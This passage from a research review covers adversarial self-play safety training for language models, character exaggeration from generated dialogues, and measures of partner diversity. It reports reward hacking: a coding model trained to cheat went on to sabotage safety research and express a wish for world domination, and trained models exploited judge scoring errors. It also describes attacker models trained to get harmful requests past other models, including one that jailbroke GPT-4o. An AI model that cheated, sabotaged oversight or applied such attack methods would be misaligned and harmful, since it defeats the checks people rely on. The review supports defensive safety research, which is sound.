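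AdvGame gives the partner a different goal. When the seed is harmless, the target is rewarded for helping and the partner for getting a good refusal. When the seed is harmful, the target is rewarded for a good refusal and the partner for getting help. A gibberish reply is now a poor result for both sides, so the game is no longer zero-sum. A further check makes the partner lose if its message changes the meaning of the seed. Otherwise, it could turn a harmful request into a harmless one and be rewarded when the target answered.

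The evidence for this design is indirect. One version of AdvGame uses much the same training algorithm as Self-RedTeam, an earlier zero-sum method in which a single model plays both roles. Disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak collection drew harmful replies 22.3% of the time with this version and 41.1% of the time with Self-RedTeam. But AdvGame also uses separate models for the two roles, so the improvement could come from the design or from the separate models.

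### One model or two

In Safety Self-Play, the same model plays both the partner, which writes the attacks, and the target, which replies. If the two roles have equal weight, training the model on the sum of their rewards would teach it nothing, because the sum is always 1. Each attack therefore has to be scored by the partner's reward and each reply by the target's, and these rewards push the same parameters towards opposite outcomes.

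Wang and colleagues see an advantage in using one model as both attacker and target, because the model can discover its own weaknesses and learn to defend against them. Wen and colleagues expect the opposing goals to interfere with each other. Paulus and colleagues add that a model that can write harmful attacks when prompted is unsafe to use as the target.

Wang's results lend some support to that last point. Safety Self-Play trains a model to refuse harmful requests, but it also makes the model good at getting such requests past other models. When used as an attacker, a model trained this way got harmful replies from GPT-4o on 59% of the test requests.

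A separate partner needs preparation because an ordinary assistant often refuses to write attacks. Paulus's group replaced the Llama partner with a version stripped of its safety training. Wen's group first fine-tuned the partner on examples of rewritten requests and the reasoning behind them.

Results are mixed on whether shared or separate models give better robustness. In Wang's experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, removing the shared model raised the average success rate of six attack methods from 2.0% to 6.2%. AdvGame and MAGIC, which use separate models, both do better than Self-RedTeam, but they also differ from it in other ways. Nobody has compared Safety Self-Play with AdvGame or MAGIC under the same judge and attacks, so the question remains open.

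### Whether the partner needs to learn

Paulus and colleagues tested whether a fixed partner, which takes less compute than a trained one, might do nearly as well. Working with Qwen2.5 7B, they trained the partner only to write in the correct format. Attacks from WildJailbreak then succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% when the partner also learned to attack. On HarmBench, the difference was only 0.4 points.

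Other parts of AdvGame's method mattered more. The judge normally compares two replies and picks the better one. When it scored each reply separately, the attack success rate on WildJailbreak rose to 30.8%, which the group attributes to the models exploiting errors in the scores. The group also generates training conversations with a running average of each model's recent versions, which smooths out sudden changes. Without this averaging, the rate rose to 49.5%.

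Wen and colleagues found a different benefit. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 7B on the disguised requests in WildJailbreak and the harmless but dangerous-sounding questions in XSTest.

| Training | Successful attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered | XSTest questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Plain requests, no partner | 12.7% | 49.6% | 99.6% |
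| Frozen partner | 12.7% | 91.6% | 81.2% |
| Partner that learns | 19.8% | 96.8% | 94.5% |

The target whose partner kept learning resisted fewer attacks than the other trained targets, but it was much better at recognising harmless requests in disguise. The target trained without a partner refused half of these requests but answered almost every XSTest question. It had probably learned to treat elaborate or unusual wording as a sign of harm. A developer who measured only successful attacks would have picked one of the two targets that refused too much.

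### Collapse and forgetting

A partner that earns reward only for success tends to repeat whatever works. For example, a developer might train a partner to play mistaken cooks and reward it when the target accepts a false claim. If mentioning twenty years of experience works, training makes such messages more probable until the partner writes little else. Once the target learns to resist them, the partner switches to anger, and the target then meets only angry cooks. Its training no longer rewards resisting appeals to experience, so that ability can fade.

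Yu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *DACE*, call the partner's half of this problem strategy collapse and the target's half adversarial forgetting. To measure collapse, they sort attacks into a grid of 12 kinds of harm and 10 broad styles of request, which gives 120 cells. If $p_b$ is the share of attacks in cell $b$, the partner has collapsed when

$$\frac{H(p)}{\log 120} < \tau, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_b p_b \log p_b$$

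for some chosen threshold $\tau$. The entropy $H$ is highest when the partner uses all cells equally and zero when it uses only one. Forgetting between steps $t_0$ and $t$ is the average rise in the success rate of attacks that already worked at step $t_0$:

$$F(t_0, t) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\text{ASR}_t(x) - \text{ASR}_{t_0}(x)\right]$$

Here $\text{ASR}_t(x)$ is the probability that attack $x$ succeeds against the target as it is at step $t$.

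MAGIC's partner is an example of collapse. Yu's group tested it on four models not used in its training. It succeeded 33.5% of the time before training, 43.9% after 150 steps of reinforcement learning, and only 14.3% after 300 steps. Its late attacks fell into 46% of the cells. Lack of variety may not fully explain the drop, because a partner that faces a very resistant target also gets few successes to learn from.

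### Rewarding variety

DACE builds on MAGIC and adds a reward for attacks in cells that the partner has neglected. It keeps an archive $A$ of successful attacks and calculates how much a new attack $x$ would raise the archive's entropy, as a fraction of the largest rise that any single attack could produce:

$$R_{\text{div}}(x) = \max\left(0,\ \frac{H(p_{A \cup \{x\}}) - H(p_A)}{\max_b \left[H(p_{A \cup \{x_b\}}) - H(p_A)\right]}\right)$$

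where $x_b$ is a hypothetical attack in cell $b$. (The published formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) Without the denominator, the reward would fade during training, since one more attack hardly changes a large archive.

In a grid with three cells that hold 6, 3 and 1 attacks, a new attack in the cell with 1 earns the full reward of 1. A new attack in the cell with 3 earns about 0.19, and one in the cell with 6 earns nothing because it makes the archive less even. Rewording an old attack therefore doesn't help the partner unless the new version belongs in a different cell.

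The partner's total reward is

$$R_P = -R_T + R_{\text{format}} + \lambda R_{\text{div}}$$

with $\lambda$ at 1 for a successful attack and 0.5 for a failed one. Failures still earn something, so the partner has a reason to explore cells where it doesn't yet know how to succeed.

The partner labels each of its attacks with the cell it belongs to, so it could earn variety reward by mislabeling them. To check for this, Yu and colleagues had an independent classifier label 4,000 attacks at each of three points in training. At the last point, the classifier agreed with the partner on 95.3% of the attacks, and those on which they disagreed had earned no more variety reward than the others.

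### Replaying old attacks

A developer can counter forgetting by continuing to mix earlier attacks into the target's training. Safety Self-Play stores attacks that the target handled badly. When choosing which to replay, it gives priority to those with the worst latest scores and those it has seldom replayed, and it drops an attack once the target handles it well. In Wang's experiments with Qwen2.5 7B, removing replay raised the average attack success rate from 2.0% to 5.1%.

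Yu's group objects that a single lucky refusal can make a dangerous attack look solved. DACE instead keeps two counts for each attack, $a$ for the times it worked and $f$ for the times it failed, and estimates its chance of success as

$$\hat p = \frac{1+a}{2+a+f}$$

A new attack enters the archive with one success, so its estimate is 2/3. If the target resists it once, the estimate falls to 1/2 and the attack stays. If the target resists it again in the same round, the estimate falls to 2/5, below the threshold of 0.45, and DACE removes it. At the start of every round, both counts shrink by 10%, so old results lose influence as the target changes.

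DACE chooses which attacks to replay by drawing a random value for each one from the range of success rates that are plausible given its past results, then taking the 32 attacks with the highest values. It therefore often replays attacks that usually work, and it also retries attacks with few trials. Each training batch for the target also contains 64 new attacks.

Both methods store messages rather than earlier versions of the partner. Stored messages are enough for a single exchange, but replaying a long argument requires a partner that can respond to what the target says next, so a developer would need to keep the earlier versions.

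### Separating the two effects

Yu and colleagues trained versions of DACE without the variety reward and without the replay pool, again with Qwen2.5 7B. The second column gives the share of the grid that recent archived attacks covered at the end of training. The third gives how often attacks from around step 100 succeeded against the final target.

| Version | Grid covered | Old attacks that succeed | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | XSTest questions answered |
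|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | – | – | 19.8% | 94.5% |
| DACE without variety reward | 34.7% | 9.4% | 15.0% | 92.4% |
| DACE without replay | 99.1% | 24.5% | 16.0% | 90.0% |
| Full DACE | 100% | 7.3% | 6.8% | 94.0% |

Each part mainly prevents the failure it was designed for. Without the variety reward, the partner explores only a third of the grid. Without replay, it explores nearly all of the grid, but old attacks succeed more than three times as often. Giving MAGIC's partner the grid as a list of options, without rewarding it for covering them, lowered the attack success rate on WildJailbreak only from 19.8% to 19.3%.

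These are among the most direct results on the value of a varied partner, but each row in the table comes from a single training run. The safety model that supplied the training reward also scored the WildJailbreak test. Full DACE's success rate was 25.7% instead of 6.8% when two other judges scored it. DACE still beat MAGIC in 22 of 24 comparisons under those judges, so its advantage looks real, but the size of the gains in the table is much less certain.

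The attacks are also spread less evenly across cells than the coverage suggests. In the last 15 training steps, DACE's partner used 88% of the cells and MAGIC's used 46%, but their entropies were 3.46 and 3.38, equivalent to about 32 and 29 equally used cells. DACE's partner still wrote most of its attacks in a few of the cells it visited. The archive was more balanced, with an entropy equivalent to about 74 equally used cells.

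### Attacks outside the training

Yu's group then tested the targets on HarmBench, using the plain requests and five automated attack methods not used in training. GPT-4o, which had not supplied any training reward, judged the responses. Across these six tests, the average attack success rate against Qwen2.5 7B was 50.1% before training, 27.5% after training with MAGIC and 23.1% with DACE. DACE's advantage over MAGIC was larger on two other models, at 6.9 points for Qwen2.5 14B and 11.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. These results also come from single runs.

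The trained models were still seriously weak in longer conversations. In another test, an attacker tried ten approaches to each harmful request, spread over several turns, and a request counted as a failure if any approach worked. The untrained Qwen2.5 7B failed on 94.9% of requests, the MAGIC target on 85.4% and the DACE target on 79.1%. Individual approaches worked 50.7% of the time against the untrained model, 43.0% against the MAGIC target and 37.5% against the DACE target. DACE's partner writes only one message per attack, so the target had no practice resisting an attacker who builds on its earlier replies.

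### The cost in usefulness

DACE's gains came with few additional needless refusals. On XSTest, the share of harmless questions answered stayed at 94.0% for Qwen2.5 7B and fell by less than 2 points for the other two models. The largest drop was with Llama on disguised harmless requests, where the share answered fell from 99.2% to 96.0%. Replay may also help limit needless refusals, because attacks that provoke them count as successful and enter the archive. Replying to old attacks adds about 25% to the number of replies generated in each round.

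All four papers report results for Qwen2.5 7B against an automated attack called PAIR, which none of them used in training. The table gives values before and after training.

| Method | Successful PAIR attacks | Disguised harmless requests answered | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Self-Play | 80.4% → 2.4% | – | MMLU: 79.5 → 72.6 |
| AdvGame | 45.0% → 7.2% | 100% → 94.4% | AlpacaEval 2: 29.9 → 27.6 |
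| MAGIC | 44.4% → 25.3% | 99.2% → 96.8% | AlpacaEval 2: 33.7 → 33.2 |
| DACE | 44.4% → 17.8% | 99.2% → 99.4% | AlpacaEval 2: 33.7 → 36.0 |

MMLU tests knowledge, and AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Only the rows for MAGIC and DACE are directly comparable. The untrained model's starting points differ widely, which shows how much the judge and attack settings affect the result.

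Safety Self-Play, whose training reward has no penalty for needless refusal, lost more general ability than any other method in the table. It refused 25.3% of the safe requests in a test called OR-Bench, fewer than any of the four other defences Wang and colleagues tested. They give no figure for the undefended model, so the increase in refusals is unknown.

The loss in helpfulness also depends on the model. With Qwen2.5 14B, MAGIC lowered the share of XSTest questions answered from 93.6% to 88.8% and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 38.1 to 31.0. For Llama, Paulus and colleagues report that the share of disguised harmless requests answered fell from 98.8% to 69.9%, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that compliance slightly decreased.

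### From harmful requests to ordinary pressure

Some of these partners use social pressure. Two of DACE's ten styles are claims of authority and appeals to emotion. But the pressure always accompanies a request that the developer has already labelled, and the target can simply refuse if the request is harmful. Refusing doesn't work with the cook, because the target has to work out whether he is right, and both giving in and standing firm can be mistakes. A target that resists every attack in these tests might still flatter him or reply angrily.

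Just as harmless seeds address needless refusals, true objections could address the stubbornness of models that practise only with mistaken users. In a design that none of the four studies tried, a developer could give the partner equal numbers of true and false objections and let it choose how to press them. The partner would earn a reward when the target accepted a false objection or rejected a true one, and a judge would check that the partner had not changed the claim. The variety reward could be based on a grid of claims and kinds of pressure.

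Character would be harder to train with an adversarial partner than factual judgement. There is no label for how warm or blunt a reply should be, so the reward would depend entirely on a judge's opinion. A partner trained against that judge might find messages that lead it to give good replies low scores, and the model would then learn to avoid those replies.

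## How generated dialogues can narrow or exaggerate a character

Suppose a developer wants the target to be playful, patient and frank. After training, it answers the cook's question about pasta with the right time and a joke about mountain goats, but it also jokes with a user who mentions chest pains. This is *caricature*, which means showing a few traits too strongly, too often or where they do not belong. The target may also have become less patient and less frank because every reply now has to be funny. This loss of part of the character's intended range of behaviour is called *narrowing*.

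Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* describes an extreme case of exaggeration from 2024. Anthropic's researchers amplified a Claude model's internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge and released the modified model for a day. When users asked it for a love story, it wrote about a car that could not wait to cross the bridge. Training on generated dialogues can exaggerate a character in a similar but milder way, and several steps in the process can cause this.

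### Keeping the most vivid reply

Suppose a judge rates the playfulness of replies from 0 to 10. The target's replies to one message have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1. The developer samples eight independent replies and trains on the most playful one. If the ratings are normally distributed, the highest of eight is on average 1.42 standard deviations above the mean:

$$3 + 1.42 \times 1 \approx 4.4$$

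The selected replies also vary less, with a standard deviation of about 0.61. If the target learns to reproduce them exactly and the developer repeats the process, treating the new ratings as normally distributed each time, the figures change as follows.

| Rounds of selection | Mean playfulness | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 0.23 |

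After three rounds, the average reply is as playful as only about one in 400 replies was at the start, and the replies are much more alike. Real training copies less exactly, so the change would be slower. Playfulness can also increase when the judge rates only general quality. If those ratings have a correlation of 0.3 with playfulness, the first round still raises mean playfulness by about 0.4.

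OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a similar case in ChatGPT, which offered a personality called Nerdy whose prompt asked for "playful use of language". After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's replies. By GPT-5.4, the Nerdy personality accounted for 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions, which works out to nearly 80 times as many mentions per response as in other responses.

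OpenAI compared replies that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same training tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets it checked, the reward for the Nerdy style was higher for replies with these words. That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but as mentions of the creatures became more common with the prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion without it.

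The habit of mentioning goblins could then grow stronger, because OpenAI reused model-written replies for supervised fine-tuning. Its data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and the investigators also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as verbal tics. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

This is good evidence that a reward for one personality can spread a mannerism to others. However, it comes from a company's investigation of its own models, and OpenAI reports no comparison with a model trained without the reward. The 76.2% is the share of datasets in which the reward favoured mentions of creatures, and doesn't measure how strongly it favoured them. Excessive warmth could spread in the same way, but it would be harder to detect than mentions of goblins because there is no single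 word to count.

### Topics that always call for the trait

Simulated users can cause the same problem through the questions they ask. In an interview that Lambert quotes, Amanda Askell of Anthropic describes an early version of the company's character training, in which the model wrote questions relevant to a trait, answered them, and ranked its answers by that trait. Relevant questions are an efficient way to teach a trait, but if every conversation meant to teach humor calls for a joke, the model gets no practice at leaving one out.

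The most relevant evidence comes from models trained on narrow subjects. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 such models, including some that had learned false facts from synthetic documents, some that gave bad medical advice and some that played a word-guessing game. The researchers recorded each model's internal activity over the first five tokens of each of 10,000 unrelated web texts, then subtracted the same model's activity from before the narrow training.

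The average difference revealed much about the training data. When the researchers amplified it while a model answered ordinary requests, the model wrote text like its training data. One model trained on documents about baking cakes began to describe a cake-baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist.

The group then gave the differences to an agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had trained on. The agent identified at least the broad subject for 91% of the models. An agent that could only chat with the models did so for 39%, even with 50 exchanges.

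Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example involves cakes, a model can lower its loss by representing cakes all the time, whatever it is reading. To test this, they replaced the part of the model's activity that lay along the difference with the corresponding activity from before training. All three models tested became worse at predicting their training texts. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the constant signal had been interfering, and the result for the third was unclear.

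Broad chat training left few or no detectable traces, which suggests that narrow data causes them, rather than fine-tuning in general. However, a trace inside a model does not necessarily exaggerate the character in its replies. The researchers had to amplify the cake signal to make it obvious, and they did not study dialogues with simulated users. The results make it plausible that training with partners who all invite jokes would leave a model with a constant tendency to joke, but they don't show how often that tendency would appear in its replies.

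### Pairs that stress the contrast

Preference training may exaggerate a trait even if the preferred replies show it in moderation. The DPO loss for one pair has the form $-\log\sigma(z)$, where $z$ grows as the target favours the chosen reply more strongly over the rejected one. This loss keeps falling as $z$ grows, so if the chosen reply is always the more playful of the two, the target can always lower the loss by favouring playful replies more strongly. The loss in supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, is lowest when the target produces playful replies exactly as often as they appear in the training data.

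The argument is only about the formula, whereas in practice developers stop training after a set amount of data and often add terms that limit how far the target changes, as Maiya's group did in Open Character Training. Their results fit the argument loosely. Lambert reports that after training, the models' scores for about 150 traits spread further apart, so the models favoured some traits and avoided others more strongly. But the training was meant to change those preferences, and it also included a second stage without pairs. A proper test would train two targets on the same chosen replies, with mild contrast in one set of pairs and strong contrast in the other.

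### Too many hostile partners

A target that mostly meets hostile users could learn to expect them. In an invented example, half of all hostile users open with a curt message, and so do 10% of ordinary users. If 60% of the training partners are hostile, the probability that a curt user is hostile is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.5}{0.6 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 88\%$$

If only 2% of real users are hostile, the same calculation gives about 9%. A target that has learned the proportions in its training data will therefore respond defensively to many people who were just in a hurry.

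Anthropic's *The persona selection model* suggests that generated dialogues could affect more of a character than the behavior they show. According to this theory, a language model first learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. Each training example then serves as evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. When Anthropic trained Claude to cheat on coding tasks, the model also sabotaged safety research and expressed a desire for world domination. The proposed explanation is that someone who cheats may well be malicious in other ways. By the same reasoning, training on dialogues in which the Assistant is mostly guarded may make it suspicious in general.

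Anthropic found that explicitly asking for the cheating during training prevented the wider misbehaviour, since cheating on request implies nothing about the Assistant's character. A developer could try something similar by stating in the system prompt that a conversation comes from a service with many abusive callers. The situation would then explain the target's caution.

Anthropic is confident that the theory explains an important part of how assistants behave, but less sure how complete it is or whether it will hold as this later training becomes longer and more intensive. The theory also doesn't directly address hostile partners. Work on adversarial partners provides closer evidence, since some of the target models refused harmless requests, but a needless refusal is a narrower fault than a suspicious manner. A direct test would be to train several target models that differ only in their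 share of hostile partners, then compare how they treat ordinary users.

### Two models with the same habits

A simulated user built from the same model as the target is likely to share its habits, and each may encourage the other. Suppose $x_t$ is the strength of a habit in message $t$, $b$ is each speaker's own tendency towards it, and $a$ is how much of it a speaker picks up from the previous message:

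$$x_{t+1} = b + a\,x_t$$

If $a$ is below 1, the conversation settles at $b/(1-a)$. With $b$ at 1.5 and $a$ at 0.5, two copies of a model reach 3, twice the level the model would show with a user who never shares the habit. With $a$ at 0.8, they reach 7.5. If only one speaker has the tendency and $a$ is 0.5, that speaker settles at 2, and the other picks up the habit and settles at 1.

Conversations between copies of Claude are the best-known example. In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic called a state they tended to reach "spiritual bliss". According to Nautilus' *Why Are These AI Chatbots Blissing Out*, 90% to 100% of the conversations quickly turned to consciousness or the nature of the models' existence. They then moved on to effusive gratitude, and by 30 turns most had reached themes such as cosmic unity.

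Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* compares this to asking an image generator to copy its own picture repeatedly until a slight bias becomes a caricature. The explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

The state is less common when the models have something to do, but it still occurs. According to a reader's comment on Astral Codex Ten that quotes the system card, it appeared within 50 turns in about 13% of automated tests where models had a task or role. Anthropic's Kyle Fish said in an interview with Rodriguez that it also appeared in conversations that began with the two models as adversaries.

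When copies of a model talk to each other, the topic they settle on varies by model. For its 2026 system card on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 200 conversations of 30 turns between copies of each of several models, after telling them they could act freely. Consciousness was the main topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations, but in fewer than 5% of those by Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Claude Haiku 4.5 talked mostly about the conversation itself, and half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty about its own experience.

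The spiritual bliss pattern had disappeared by the 4.5 generation, but other repetitive patterns replaced it. Most of Opus 4.6's conversations shrank to an exchange of single emoji. In 55% of its conversations, Mythos Preview ended up repeatedly discussing why the conversation would not end. Some pairs invented a task for themselves at the start but lost track of it within a few turns. Anthropic isn't sure whether to call these patterns personalities or just trained habits of style.

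Different models also influence each other. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, either with a copy of themselves or with another model. They then converted the final replies into lists of numbers that represent meaning and style. When models debated copies of themselves, each model's final replies formed a separate cluster, even when the models didn't have to take a side.

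When two different models debated each other, their final replies were on average 23.6% closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. The influence was often uneven. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku moved about a quarter of the way. Models also picked up some of their partners' habits, talking more about the conversation itself when paired with Haiku and flattering more when paired with GPT-4o mini, Qwen 3.5 or Gemini Flash Lite.

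The debates also provide some evidence against simple amplification, because copies of a model without assigned sides settled on a characteristic opinion and did not push each other to extremes. So a conversation can amplify a shared style without making shared opinions more extreme.

These studies show that transcripts of conversations between similar models can contain exaggerated habits. None of them had one speaker imitate a human user, and none trained a model on the conversations. It is reasonable to expect that a target model trained on such transcripts would pick up the habits, but the studies did not test this.

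### Measuring exaggeration

Researchers were measuring caricature in simulated people before character training became common. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) asked GPT-4 to write as members of various groups. When it wrote as a nonbinary person on the topic of computers and electronics, it produced text about identity and activism instead.

They define caricature by two conditions. The first is *individuation*, which means that one can tell the simulated person's texts from those of an unspecified "person". They measured it by the accuracy of a classifier trained to separate the two. The second is *exaggeration*, which means that the text is more about the character than about the subject. To measure it, they found words typical of the character and words typical of the topic, and used them to define a direction $V$ from topic to character. The score is

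$$E = \frac{\cos(S_{p,t}, V) - \cos(S_{t}, V)}{\cos(S_{p}, V) - \cos(S_{t}, V)}$$

where $S_{p,t}$ is the character's text on the topic, $S_t$ is an unspecified person's text on it, and $S_p$ is what the character writes when given no topic. Each cosine measures how far a text points towards the character. If the three cosines are 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 in that order, $E$ is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5. A score of 0 means that the text reads like anyone's answer, and a score near 1 means that it reads as if nobody had asked a question.

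The group tested 15 descriptions of people on 30 subjects, each in a general and a specific form. General, uncontroversial subjects such as health produced the most exaggeration, and specific ones produced much less. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration scores were highest for nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative people. A low score did not guarantee a fair portrayal, since posts by a simulated "woman" scored low even though some enthused about vacuum cleaners. *Shachi* (2025), a framework for simulations with many model-driven agents, reproduces the study with GPT-3.5-turbo.

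A simulated user described in detail, with the cook's altitude, recipe and pressure cooker, should be less of a caricature than one described only as an elderly man from the mountains. The measure could also be applied to the target, with the trained target as the character $p$ and the same model before training as the unspecified person. If the answer about pasta scored close to 1, it would contain plenty of playfulness and little about cooking.

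A *persona vector* measures a trait from a model's internal activity instead of its wording. It resembles the Assistant Axis but tracks a single trait. As Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a language model writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that suppress it, and the vector $v$ is the difference between the average activity in the two cases. Adding a multiple of $v$ to a model's activity strengthens the trait almost in proportion to the amount added, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Lambert also lists monitoring as a use of these vectors.

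The same measurement can screen training data. For each conversation, the developer compares the proposed training reply $y$ with the reply $y_0$ that the target would currently give:

$$\Delta = \langle a(y), v\rangle - \langle a(y_0), v\rangle$$

Here $a(y)$ is the target's average activity during reply $y$. A large positive $\Delta$ means that training on $y$ would push the target towards the trait. That is welcome if the user wants a birthday toast, but it is a warning sign if they are asking about a bill. The proportional response to steering is evidence that $v$ tracks the trait, but it does not show how many exaggerated replies a screen would catch. Screening also requires the developer to name the trait in advance, and nobody would have thought to build a vector for goblins before they appeared.

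### What helps

The most obvious remedy is to include ordinary conversations in which the trait should not appear. For example, the cook might ask how long to boil pasta, and the preferred reply would just tell him. This follows from the explanation by Minder and colleagues, since the examples would no longer all share one feature. Adding harmless requests to harmful ones served a similar purpose in safety training. The ordinary conversations should use the same partners and format as the others. Otherwise the target could learn to be playful with one kind of user and plain with another, whatever they ask.

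Mixing in unrelated general data has more direct support. Minder and colleagues added web text to 40,000 training documents about false facts. Adding one web text for every ten documents reduced the traces considerably, and with equal numbers of each, the agent on average could do no better than name the broad subject. However, the models also learned the false facts less well, especially a small Llama model. The researchers also used web text to test for the traces, so some of the improvement may come from training on the same kind of text.

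Earlier general training does not seem to be enough. The researchers repeated the comparison with base models, so that the difference included all the chat training as well as the later narrow training. The agent identified the narrow subject about as well as before. A developer should therefore mix the general data into character training itself.

Changing the judge to prevent exaggeration can also remove variety. If the judge always keeps the reply closest to an ideal playfulness of 3, the mean in the earlier example stays at 3, but the standard deviation falls from 1 to about 0.2 after one round, making the replies nearly identical in playfulness. If the judge instead discards only replies above 5 and chooses among the rest on grounds unrelated to playfulness, the mean is about 2.9 and the standard deviation about 0.94, so most of the variety survives.

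OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI's account therefore doesn't show how well these measures work. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, OpenAI added an instruction to avoid mentioning the creatures and published a command that removes it.

Using several models to write the training replies should dilute the habits of each. If four models write equal shares and one often mentions goblins, goblins from that model will appear in at most a quarter of the data, but the target model will also be trained on the habits of the other three. Ko and Geiping's results only partly support using different models for the two sides of a conversation, because the models lost some of their own habits but also picked up flattery from each other. Neither arrangement has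 been tested directly here.

Finally, the developer has to test the target on prompts unrelated to its character. Standard tests are not designed for this, and the goblins did not lower any score. According to Lambert, neither OpenAI's offline tests nor its trials with users caught an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o far too flattering. Talking to a model may not be enough either, since the chat-only agent rarely worked out what the narrow models had learned. A useful test counts distinctive words and measures traits in replies to plain requests, before and after training, with and without the prompt that sets the personality.

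### When a strong character is intended

A developer may object that the character is meant to be recognisable. Users can value such a character highly. Lambert recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, users protested so intensely that the company restored it for paying users within about a day. Cheng and colleagues likewise treat individuation alone as harmless, since a character may have good reason to answer differently from everyone else.

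The difference is how the display changes with the situation. In this invented example, the developer decides in advance how playful the target should be in three cases, on the same 0-to-10 scale.

| Request | Intended | Strong character | Caricature | Narrowed character |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A toast for a friend's birthday | 7 | 7 | 8 | 2 |
| The cooking time for pasta | 3 | 3 | 7 | 2 |
| Advice about chest pains | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

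The strong character and the caricature are about equally playful in the toast, so toasts alone would not distinguish them, but the chest pains example would. The narrowed character handles the chest pains well, but its toast would disappoint the guests.

The developer also needs to check the other traits in the constitution, because a target can be as playful as intended but no longer frank. The developer should also check that when a user asks for a plain answer, the target changes its manners but not its values, and is still honest and patient.

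## How the diversity of partners is measured

Adding partners to a training set broadens it only if they behave differently. A developer can write a hundred profiles with different ages, jobs and tempers and still get users who all accept the first answer and say thank you. To check whether the partners differ, the developer has to compare the finished conversations. The result depends on whether the developer compares the wording, the users' conduct, or the effect of that conduct on the model being trained.

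### Variety of wording

The cheapest measure counts repeated phrases. An *n-gram* is a run of $n$ words, and distinct-$n$ is the share of n-grams in a collection that differ from one another:

$$\text{distinct-}n = \frac{\text{number of different } n\text{-grams}}{\text{total number of } n\text{-grams}}$$

One measure of diversity is the share of word pairs in a collection that are distinct, which was reported for Ash, the mental health chatbot. This share falls as a collection grows because common phrases recur, so comparisons are fair only between collections of about the same size.

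*Self-BLEU* compares whole texts. It takes each conversation in turn, measures how much of its wording also appears in the others, and averages the results, so a lower value means more variety. A third measure uses *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. If $e_i$ is the embedding of text $i$, the average distance between $n$ texts is

$$D = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(e_i,e_j)\bigr)$$

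Suppose one cook replies, "That's nonsense, I've lived here twenty years," and another replies, "Rubbish, two decades in the mountains taught me otherwise." The replies share no word pair, so distinct-2 is 100%, but both cooks appeal to experience and the same answer would suit both. Embeddings would probably place them close together. But embeddings can also understate diversity. "Does pasta take longer up here?" and "Pasta doesn't take longer up here" have similar embeddings because they share a subject, even though one cook is asking and the other is arguing.

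Simulators with more varied wording can behave less realistically. Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, had seven simulators repeat the tasks from 1,000 real chatbot conversations in 16 subject areas. On a standard measure of vocabulary variety, real users scored 59 and the six role-play simulators scored between 112 and 153. UserLM-8b, the simulator fine-tuned on WildChat, had the lowest score, 21, but still came closest to real users in what it asked for and how it reacted to replies. It had an advantage because some of the test conversations came from WildChat.

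### The effective number of partners

The *Vendi score*, which Friedman and Dieng introduced in 2023, estimates how many different items a collection contains in effect. For $n$ partners, let $K$ be a table in which the entry $K_{ij}$ gives the similarity of partners $i$ and $j$, from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical. Divide the table by $n$ and find its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_n$, which are never negative and add up to 1. The score is

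$$\text{VS} = \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i\log\lambda_i\right)$$

where a zero eigenvalue contributes nothing to the sum. For four partners that form two identical pairs,

$$\frac{K}{4} = \frac14\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The eigenvalues are ½, ½, 0 and 0, the exponent is $\log 2$, and the score is 2. Four identical partners would score 1 and four with nothing in common would score 4. If three were identical and the fourth had nothing in common with them, the eigenvalues would be ¾, ¼, 0 and 0, and the score would be about 1.75, because the set is less balanced. (The variety reward in DACE uses the same kind of entropy, but over a fixed grid of attack types.)

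Triaridis, Sharp and Jojic (2026), in *Mine, Sample, Render*, applied the score to webpages. They had GPT-5.5 design ten pages for each of 100 requests. When the pages were compared by appearance, each set of ten scored about 2.4 on average, so the model had in effect produced two or three different designs per request.

The score depends heavily on how one defines similarity. Triaridis and his co-authors calculate it from the distance between two embeddings:

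$$K_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$
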